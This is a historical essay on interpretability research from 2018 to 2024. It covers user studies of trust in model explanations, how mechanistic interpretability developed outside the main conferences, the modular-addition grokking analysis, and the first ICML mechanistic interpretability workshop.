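Few workshops focused on such tests. The organisers of *Interpretability and Robustness in Audio, Speech, and Language*, a NeurIPS workshop in December 2018, worried that small amounts of specially constructed noise could fool a speech recogniser, and suspected that such systems had learned only superficial patterns. Their concern was the robustness of a model's predictions, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the robustness of explanations. The workshop drew over 300 people, according to the Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS Workshop on IRASL*. Judging by the 31 titles on the workshop's website, hardly any of its papers tested explanations.

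The workshop Debugging Machine Learning Models was closer to the subject. It took place in May 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference. Adebayo organised it with five others, including Caruana and Steinhardt. In the workshop description, Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) wrote of "certain safety challenges", in the sense of operational safety, in models that affect hiring, bail, parole and lending. They asked how to ensure that debugging tools find true errors, since anyone who runs enough checks will find something by chance. Rudin gave an invited opinion piece, "Don't debug your black box, replace it".

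There were some links to people concerned with alignment. ICLR (2019) lists OpenAI as a sponsor and gives Steinhardt's affiliations as OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on risks from advanced AI. Adebayo also had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, acknowledged in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Some of the money came from these organizations, but the workshop's stated aims didn't mention deceptive or power-seeking systems.

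### From pixels to internal components

Other researchers ran experiments with human users, which can show whether an explanation helps someone but not whether it is faithful. Explanations in mechanistic interpretability need to be faithful too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* argues that the study of internal computations also needs sound benchmarks, and later workshops presented some for circuits and steering.

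Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever a language model reads a French sentence. This is a correlation, like a saliency map that happens to cover the bird. The researcher can test whether the model uses the neuron by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the model gets worse at French. But the later layers may rarely have received a zero there in training, so the model may get worse because the value is unfamiliar, just as Hooker's network failed on blanked-out photographs because they were unfamiliar. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying in the neuron's value from a run on another real input, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the network's other activations. Retraining doesn't help, because a retrained network could develop a different mechanism from the one under study.

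## The turn to users and human-centred explanation, 2018–2022

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. A doctor may misread it, ignore it, or take its presence as a sign that the model is right. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had called for experiments with users, but many researchers still judged explanations by whether they found them clear themselves. Tim Miller, who had surveyed social science research on explanation, saw this as "inmates running the asylum", as Kaur, Nori and colleagues recount in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020).

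Four sets of experiments from this period tested how users behave. The full papers all appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and a short version of the earliest paper appeared at WHI in 2018. Hanna Wallach, an invited speaker at the first WHI, and her Microsoft Research colleague Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote three of the four.

### What people make of an accuracy figure

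An extended abstract in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (WHI) was about whether people trust a model more when told it is accurate. For the full version, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about the two people, guessed whether one wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

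The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All these figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on 500 other daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%.

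Before this feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After the feedback it still had an effect, but accounted for only 1.4%. It was reasonable to keep giving the stated figure some weight, because a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 dates right about 13% of the time. One mediocre score is therefore weak evidence against a figure based on hundreds of cases.

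In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%) had no detectable effect on participants once they had seen it get only 55% right, but it still affected those who had seen a perfect score. In a third, with 1,042 people, the observed accuracy influenced participants whether they had been told 50% or 90%. With this wider gap between the stated figures, the stated accuracy had an effect even after participants saw a score of 55%, so the second experiment may have been too small to detect one.

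Participants in these experiments saw no explanations, but the results matter for interpretability because they show that a single number on the screen can change how far people follow a model. A researcher who wants to attribute increased trust to an explanation has to rule out this effect. Yin and colleagues warned that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently from people earning $1.50 plus a bonus of at most $4.

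Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people more than its confidence in each prediction did. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, made accuracy figures easier to understand with familiar analogies, but this did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more sensibly.

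### Does a visible model help people correct it?

Caruana had argued that people can find a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea on 3,800 people in four preregistered experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either could or couldn't see its weights. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose the apartments and weights so that both models gave the same predictions for typical apartments. Any difference between the groups with a model therefore came from how the model looked.

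After some practice, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The table shows average results for ten typical apartments.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
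| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people were best at predicting the output of the small, visible model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the hidden eight-feature model, and their own estimates were no more accurate. All four groups with a model would have made more accurate estimates by copying its predictions.

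The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000, which was clearly too much. The researchers had expected people who could see this weight to correct the mistake better, but those people stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't see the weight.

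A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results. The third, with 1,000, did not. This time people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Showing people the model's own weights did not significantly change how closely they followed it on typical apartments, and no longer made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

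Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing so many weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They also suspected that people in the first two experiments had anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they removed the guessing step and showed half of the participants a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but only if they hadn't been shown the message.

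The hidden model's advantage was partly luck. People who couldn't see its weights wrongly assumed that it would account for the strange layout, so they expected a lower price and then gave one. The experiments also showed the weights to laypeople while they judged one apartment after another, whereas in the pneumonia project, doctors and researchers studied the model before anyone used it on a patient. The results are a good reason to doubt that a nurse will notice a faulty weight during a busy shift, but they don't show that a careful review beforehand would miss it.

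### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur and colleagues, who included Caruana, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and then planted such problems in census data about income. They changed, for instance, the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. A model trained on these data predicts a sudden jump in income at 38.

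In one study, eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model with one of two tools. Six used plots of a generalized additive model, the kind of model Caruana had used for pneumonia, and five used SHAP on a black-box model. Only four of the eleven noticed anything wrong with the ages, and one looked at the jump and decided that it "makes sense". Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

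The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Compared with people who saw the real charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable but about as willing to deploy it. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral.

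The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's. People answered factual questions about them more accurately, reported less mental effort, and were more suspicious of the rearranged versions. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. It also shows a weakness in Caruana's approach, because the jump at 38 was clearly visible and most people missed it or explained it away.

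Neither study had a group without a tool, so they can't show whether the tools made data scientists better or worse at finding problems. The survey participants also couldn't explore the data themselves. The most worrying result is that many people recommended deployment even though the rearranged charts gave them a nonsensical explanation.

### Explanations and the accuracy of human-AI teams

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, people with AI help reached 74.6%, and the AI alone reached 87.0%. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it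 gives them no true information about the AI.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer and extra for high scores. On the reviews, they couldn't reach the top bonuses just by copying the AI.

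Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words that LIME had picked as important or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a sentence or two of argument adapted from a test-preparation book. Some versions explained only the recommended answer, some also explained the runner-up, and an "adaptive" version added the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

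On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those also shown LIME's highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing confidence on any of the three tasks. With around 100 people in each group, the beer results make it unlikely that explanations add more than about one percentage point.

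This average combines two opposite effects. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 42 and wrong on 8. Suppose an explanation makes people one percentage point more accurate when the AI is right and five points less accurate when it is wrong. On average, they would get 0.42 more reviews right in the first group and 0.40 fewer in the second, so the total would hardly change. An argument for the recommended answer had a similar effect on the beer reviews and logic questions, improving accuracy when the AI was right and reducing it when the AI was wrong.

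But explanations don't always make people trust the AI too much. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, and they may have learned to ignore the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The adaptive version made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but it didn't improve their overall accuracy.

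The participants were crowd workers doing everyday tasks, so the result doesn't rule out gains for experts. Radiologists in work cited by Hatherley and colleagues did become more accurate with saliency maps. But comparing explanations with a plain confidence score was a stricter test than most earlier work had used, and an explanation method that can't beat such a score has little to offer people making this kind of decision.

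### Who should judge an explanation

The case for treating explanation as part of human-computer interaction starts with what "interpretable" means. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that researchers can't measure directly, but they can change the number of features or show the weights and then measure what people do. If seeing a model's weights makes people worse at correcting it, it is a mistake to call the model interpretable because it looks clear. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* similarly ties interpretability to how well a user's expectations of a system match its behaviour.

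Miller's survey also gave reasons to think that typical explanations have the wrong form. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, they pick out a few causes, and they get little from probabilities, so a SHAP chart with dozens of scores suits them poorly. Some machine-learning researchers took up these findings. The programme of ICML's 2018 WHI includes "Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees", where a "foil" is the outcome that someone had expected instead.

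The reply is that users are bad judges of whether an explanation is true. Herman had warned in 2017 that rewarding explanations people like could make them less faithful, and the team experiments contain an example. The researcher who chose phrases for the reviews picked convincing ones without trying to find out which words the AI had used. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the adaptive version of these phrases, compared with 57% when it came with confidence alone. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Participants' accuracy was not significantly better in either case.

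This objection is strong against rating scales and weaker against experiments that measure decisions, though even there a persuasive but false explanation can raise accuracy when the AI is much better than its user. A hospital that only wants more correct decisions may not mind. But someone looking for an error like the asthma one needs an explanation that matches the model, and user satisfaction can't show that it does. Showing that requires the kind of test that Adebayo and Hooker had worked on, followed by a separate experiment to find out whether people can use the result.

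### WHI's last editions and the human-centred workshops

The organisers of a workshop held in Stockholm on the same weekend as the 2018 WHI defined explainable AI by its users. Their announcement, which the Amsterdam research institute ILLC posted as *Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2018), describes systems that explain themselves "with the intent of improving the user's performance on a related task". WHI was slower to focus on users. Most of its 2018 papers proposed or analysed methods, with exceptions such as the talk on stated accuracy and the role-based model of users.

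In 2019, WHI was part of Human In the Loop Learning, whose ten organisers included Kim, Varshney and Weller. The merged workshop covered data annotation, visualisation and interpretability. Interpretability had its own session, ICML's *Interpretability Contributed Talks* (2019).

In December 2019 Weller helped organise another broad meeting, the NeurIPS *Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning*, with speakers from machine learning, human-computer interaction, ethics and law. Its six concerns were interpretability, fairness, accountability, transparency, security and privacy. The organisers wanted to reduce the harms of "big data technologies" in areas such as medicine and welfare, so their aim was closer to operational safety than to alignment. Kim and Doshi-Velez gave talks. NeurIPS held further human-centred workshops in 2021 and 2022.

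CHI had hosted a workshop on human-centred machine learning in 2016, the year WHI began. *Emerging Perspectives in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Ramos, Suh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a successor that would look at machine learning in terms of human goals. The nine organisers, including Bansal, complained that the subject was still too small to have its own subcommittee at CHI. Only one of the workshop's three themes was about explanation and fairness; the other two were tools that let non-experts build models and richer ways for people to work with models.

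The fifth WHI took place online on 17 July 2020. Its organisers were Weller, Kim, Varshney, Alice Xiang, Amit Dhurandhar, Dennis Wei and Umang Bhatt. The short description on ICML's site closely follows the one from 2017, but the call for papers, ICML's *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2020), added a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and asked for tools that would suit lawyers, policymakers, finance experts or medical professionals. The invited speakers included Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School, Sandra Wachter, who had disputed the right to explanation, and Li Xuchun of Singapore's financial regulator.

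The list of topics still included rule learning, additive models and the psychology of concept learning. It did not include experiments on whether explanations help people, although such papers could have fitted under other headings. WHI had begun to invite people who use explanations, but the main studies of that use appeared at CHI.

It also competed with ICML's *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery* (2020), which met on the same day and had speakers from fields such as physics and behavioural science. ICML's *XXAI* met the next day. Its organisers wanted to extend explainable AI to other kinds of model and to explanations "optimally structured for the human", including dialogue. They described "robust heatmap-based explanations" as a success of the field, which is hard to reconcile with the tests of the previous three years. A poster by Bhatt and others was about explaining models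 to people outside the organisations that build them. Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues published revised papers from the workshop as an open-access book, *xxAI* (2022).

The fifth WHI seems to have been the last. It isn't clear why, but a split in its broad subject is a more likely reason than lack of interest, since ICML hosted three interpretability workshops that year. People who wanted to discuss users, law or fairness could go to the human-centred meetings, and in the next few years others went to workshops on particular applications such as medicine.

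## 2021–2023: specialised workshops, and mechanistic research outside the conferences

The last WHI was held in 2020. According to the official programmes, ICML and NeurIPS still had a general workshop on interpretability in 2021 but none in 2022, and it is arguable whether they had one in 2023. The next clear example was in 2024. From 2021 to 2023, mechanistic interpretability was growing mostly outside the conferences, in an online journal, on a company's website and on a forum about AI risk.

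### What the programmes show

ICML's *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021) was a general workshop, held online on 23 July 2021. The speakers included Rudin, Doshi-Velez and three of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Mukund Sundararajan gave a talk called "Analysis Not Explainability". In ICML's programme, the organisers complained that explainable AI had no theoretical definition and that nobody knew how to evaluate whether an explanation was correct. They hoped to influence medical diagnosis, finance and autonomous driving, so the safety they mentioned was operational safety in those fields. The workshop's proceedings (2021) include a paper by Felix Biessmann whose title reports that quality metrics "With and Without Humans In the Loop Are Not Correlated". If that holds widely, it will be hard to validate cheaper proxies for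 human studies, as Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to do.

AIhub's *What's coming up at #ICML2021?* (2021) lists 30 workshops. Besides the general interpretability workshop, two covered parts of the subject. One was on algorithmic recourse, or what people can change to get a different decision from a model. The other, ICML's *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, took place on the same day as the general workshop. Its organisers wanted doctors to be able to verify predictions, because healthcare "requires a higher level of safety and security". One poster applied the stability measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to models that predict deaths from clinical notes. Another presented a network for outlining organs in scans, and its abstract doesn't mention interpretability. The healthcare workshop ran again in 2022 and 2023, and the abstract of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine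 Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* is mostly the same as the first workshop's.

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues, 2021) lists 60 workshops, of which only one, *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, had interpretability or explainability in its title. Its organisers wrote that they were narrowing the subject to developers and researchers who need to find faults in their own models.

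NeurIPS had no interpretability workshop in 2022. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that the conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59%. The rate was 46% the year before and 35% the year after. A good interpretability proposal would have had decent odds in 2022, so lack of room probably doesn't explain the absence. The chairs may still have received such proposals and rejected them, but they named privacy, fairness and causality as popular topics among the submissions, and not interpretability. The chairs in 2021 and 2023 also left it out.

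ICML 2022's only interpretability workshop was the one on healthcare, but other workshops covered interpretability as a secondary topic. Weller and Bhatt, who had helped organise the last WHI, ran one on collaboration between people and machines, and wrote that good teamwork needs attention to explainability. Another, on responsible decision-making, listed interpretability after fairness, privacy and robustness. A workshop at ICML 2023 included interpretability among the features that generative models need before companies can deploy them.

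XAI in Action, one of 58 workshops at NeurIPS 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*), is the hardest to classify as specialised or general. Its organisers limited it to applications because there were so many methods that it had become unclear what each was for. But the applications included medicine, natural science, auditing, fairness, language and law. Adebayo spoke about faithfulness, and Ulrike von Luxburg asked whether explanations can have theoretical guarantees. NeurIPS's page for the workshop also lists papers co-written by Caruana, Kim and Weller. Much of this would have been familiar to a WHI regular, so it seems fair to call the workshop general in practice.

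The same NeurIPS conference hosted *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, a workshop on tracing a model's behavior to causes such as its training data and internal components. Its subject was narrower, but it attracted people who had rarely appeared at interpretability workshops. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote three of the papers. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three others, who had recently used sparse autoencoders on language models, also had a paper there.

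### Where mechanistic research grew

Much of the early work appeared in Distill, an online journal that published interactive articles about machine learning. In *Zoom In* (2020), the first article in the journal's "Circuits" series, Chris Olah and colleagues examined individual neurons in an image network and the weights between them. They found a car detector that responds to windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition.

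Distill stopped publishing in 2021 because its editors were exhausted and had come to think that researchers could publish similar articles themselves. Anthropic, the AI company Olah co-founded, began publishing its own in December 2021 on a website called Transformer Circuits. These articles covered language models, and one described induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could name.

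Other researchers posted their results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion website whose readers were interested in mechanistic work because of AI safety, though many of the experiments were on toy problems.

Natural language processing also had an academic workshop for this sort of research, BlackboxNLP, which has met at the field's conferences since 2018. Its early contributors often used probes to find out what grammatical information language models encode. By its sixth edition, BlackboxNLP (2023) listed "reverse engineering of neural computations" among its topics. That edition accepted 29 full papers and 17 abstracts.

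The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, held online on 9 December 2022, was the closest NeurIPS came that year to a venue for alignment researchers. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), an announcement on the forum LessWrong, invited papers on hidden triggers that make a network suddenly change its behaviour, and on how to stop AI agents from pursuing unintended subgoals. Both are concerns of alignment safety, though hidden triggers would also matter to users such as hospitals.

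In 2023 mechanistic researchers held a meeting of their own at MIT. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) announced another, held in Boston in August 2024. The senior organisers of the Boston meeting were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Bau, who had written about the NIPS debate as a student and had a laboratory at Northeastern University.

### How a small transformer adds

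*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, ICLR 2023) contains the best-known small result of these years. In grokking, a network quickly gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then suddenly gets the new ones right after much more training. Researchers at OpenAI had noticed this on arithmetic problems, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

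They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs in training. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' size or order.

A clock gives the idea behind the method it learned. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, which is addition modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes an angle of 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network doesn't store angles. It stores each number's cosine and sine, which for 7 are −0.866 and −0.5, and for 8 are −0.5 and −0.866. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the total:

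cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

An angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock, has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. There is no need to take the remainder separately, because 450° and 90° are the same point on the circle.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c by how close its angle is to the total. A third identity does this:

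cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c

On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. On each circle, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5, each of its neighbours totals −1.97, and the highest-scoring wrong answer totals 2.59. The real network gives the five circles somewhat different weights.

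Nanda and colleagues had guessed this method from periodic patterns in the weights, and people can see patterns in almost anything, so the checks matter more than the guess. They checked it in several ways:

- They broke the table that turns each number into activations down into waves of different frequencies. Only a handful of frequencies were present to any great extent, whereas a table of unrelated entries would have contained all of them.
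- They compared the network's scores for all possible answers with the formula. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variation.
- They looked at the neurons in the middle. For most of them, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained the activations well, and the network worked almost as well when the researchers substituted the formula's values for the real ones.
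- They removed the five frequencies from the activations, and the network failed. When they kept those five and removed everything else, it did slightly better than before.

The last test is the most convincing. The failure alone would be weak evidence, because the network might only have been reacting to unfamiliar values. But the network also succeeded after losing everything that was irrelevant according to the explanation, which is hard to account for if the explanation is wrong. A saliency map for the sum would have shown that both numbers matter, which is obvious without one.

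The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues follow how the method developed during training. Through roughly the first 1,400 passes over the training data, the network memorised the examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the five circles, but it still failed on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Over the next few thousand passes, a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights than the general method does. The test results improved only after this. The apparently sudden improvement was therefore the end of a slow process that the usual scores had not shown. The researchers hoped that similar measures could give warning of abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models, an aim closer to alignment safety than to checking a diagnosis.

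Modular addition, however, has a neat mathematical solution that a researcher can recognise. There may be no such solution for a chatbot's tasks, such as writing an email. Even for addition, the mechanism depends on details of the network. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues, including Tegmark, found that a modest change to the attention layer led to a different method, in which the network averages the two points instead of multiplying them. For 7 and 8 on the clock, the average points to 7.5, and doubling that angle gives 3 o'clock. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. The network relies on other circles for those. Two networks can therefore give the same answers by different methods, as Rudin had pointed out about COMPAS and its imitations.

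### Why the work stayed apart

Publishing habits seem to be the main reason mechanistic research appeared outside the conferences. Nanda and Tom Lieberum first posted the grokking analysis on the Alignment Forum in August 2022, where readers could comment within hours. Anthropic's articles were interactive and too long for a conference's page limit. The LessWrong announcement of the 2022 safety workshop included a section explaining how academic workshops work, which suggests its organisers didn't expect readers to be regular attendees. Still, these habits didn't rule out a workshop, since ICML's 2021 event asked for only two to four pages and let authors publish the same work elsewhere.

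Reviewers' standards are a less convincing explanation. Mechanistic researchers often said that reviewers wanted benchmark scores and had little patience for close studies of one small network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) calls that workshop a "lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy", implying that the field had lacked it. Yet in 2023 ICLR accepted the grokking paper and a study of how the language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, and NeurIPS took *The Clock and the Pizza* later that year. Main-conference reviewers are normally stricter than workshop reviewers, so by 2023 their standards can't have been much of an obstacle, though people who remembered earlier rejections may not have submitted papers.

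Funding from outside academia probably made it easier for mechanistic research to develop apart from the conferences. Anthropic paid its own researchers and charitable funders concerned about AI risk supported others, so they had less need of the publications that academics rely on for jobs and grants. Such funders continued to help after the field had its own workshops. For instance, organisers asked for a grant on the Manifund page *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*. But researchers who don't need academic jobs can still take part in conferences, as Google's regularly had at WHI.

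Different aims do not fully explain the separation between the group explaining decisions to doctors and the group reverse-engineering networks to make advanced AI safe. The organisers of the vision workshop drew a similar contrast in their funding request, between traditional methods that "shed some light" on decisions and a scientific study of a network's inner workings, but they had an obvious reason to make their subject sound new. The organisers of ICML's 2021 workshop were also interested in "the internal mechanisms" of deep networks, and listed the meaning of what a network encodes as an open problem. Some of the people were the same too. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the grokking paper, had organised the reliability workshop that met on the day of the first WHI.

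Still, the people involved thought there was a gap between older and newer interpretability research. Chhavi Yadav, an organiser of XAI in Action, helped run its successor at NeurIPS 2024. The call for papers, which Yadav (2024) posted as *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop : Interpretability in Action*, invited mechanistic papers and described a workshop that "aims to bridge classical interpretability research with modern methods for foundation models".

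### Did mechanistic researchers ignore earlier work?

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made this criticism on the Alignment Forum itself. In *Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), he argued that researchers concerned with AI risk had cut themselves off from the wider field and were rediscovering its ideas under new names. One of his examples was superposition, since academics had for years studied entangled representations and how to disentangle them. He was also sceptical of toy problems whose answers researchers can recognise in advance, such as modular addition.

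Activation patching is perhaps a better example than superposition. At BlackboxNLP in 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts described swapping activations between two runs of a network, which they called "interchange interventions". The same year, a NeurIPS paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues used a similar method to find the components behind gender bias in language models. Someone who learned the technique from forum posts might not have known that academic papers had described it before most of those posts were written.

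The charge of ignorance of earlier work is too strong for some of the main articles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on Anthropic's website, discusses disentanglement and older neuroscience work on sparse coding at length. It also works out when superposition should occur in a small network and tests the prediction, so it does more than rename an old idea. In research on grokking, others had seen signs of circular structure in networks trained on modular addition, but Nanda and colleagues explained how the network used the circles and tested their explanation.

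Casper's complaint seems fairest when applied to the community's reading habits, which were already changing. Geiger co-authored one of Nanda's three papers at ATTRIB in December 2023.

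## 2024: the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML or NeurIPS took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The organisers were Fazl Barez of Oxford, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin of Berkeley, Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Max Tegmark of MIT. Nanda, Chan, Tegmark and Geiger had all co-written papers on mechanistic interpretability in the previous few years. Nanda described the workshop as a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy.

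In their call for papers, the organisers invited submissions of four or eight pages on anything that authors could convincingly argue advanced the field (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024). Besides ordinary research, they wanted rigorous negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of poorly explained ideas, and position papers. They evidently expected some papers from outside universities and companies, because they advised people without an institutional email address to register early on the submission site, which could take two weeks to approve them.

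The workshop accepted 93 papers and awarded prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250 to the top three. Two more papers received honourable mentions without prize money.

### First prize: concepts as vectors

The winning paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), is about the last step of a language model, where the model turns the text so far into a vector c and compares it with a vector w for each word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(c · w). Park, Choe and colleagues asked what it would mean for such a model to have a vector for "animal". Adding this vector to c should make animal words more likely. It should not change how likely "dog" is compared with "eagle", because a vector that did so would mix "animal" with "mammal".

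In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 1), "eagle" has (1, −1) and "rose" has (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is (1, 0). Adding it to c raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 1 and doesn't change the score of "rose". The odds of "dog" against "rose" therefore grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, while the odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their difference, (0, 2), is perpendicular to "animal".

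Park and colleagues proved that if exact concept vectors exist, the vector for a broad concept is always perpendicular to the differences between its subtypes' vectors. A set of categories then forms a shape with one category at each corner. For mammal, bird, reptile and fish, the shape is a tetrahedron.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, after whitening its word vectors, which means rescaling them so that they spread out equally in all directions. They took 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers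 shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

They also calculated the effect of adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to c. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, though, so the log-odds for many individual word pairs did shift.

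A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the same code finds the same perpendicular vectors and neat shapes in nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and in animal categories when the model's word vectors are random and untrained. The post attributes this to whitening and the number of dimensions. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, and two random vectors of that size are nearly perpendicular, since the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

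The post also makes a weaker objection, that "joy" and "sadness" came out perpendicular although they are opposites. By Park and colleagues' definition, any word that isn't about joy should score zero on "joy", including words about sadness.

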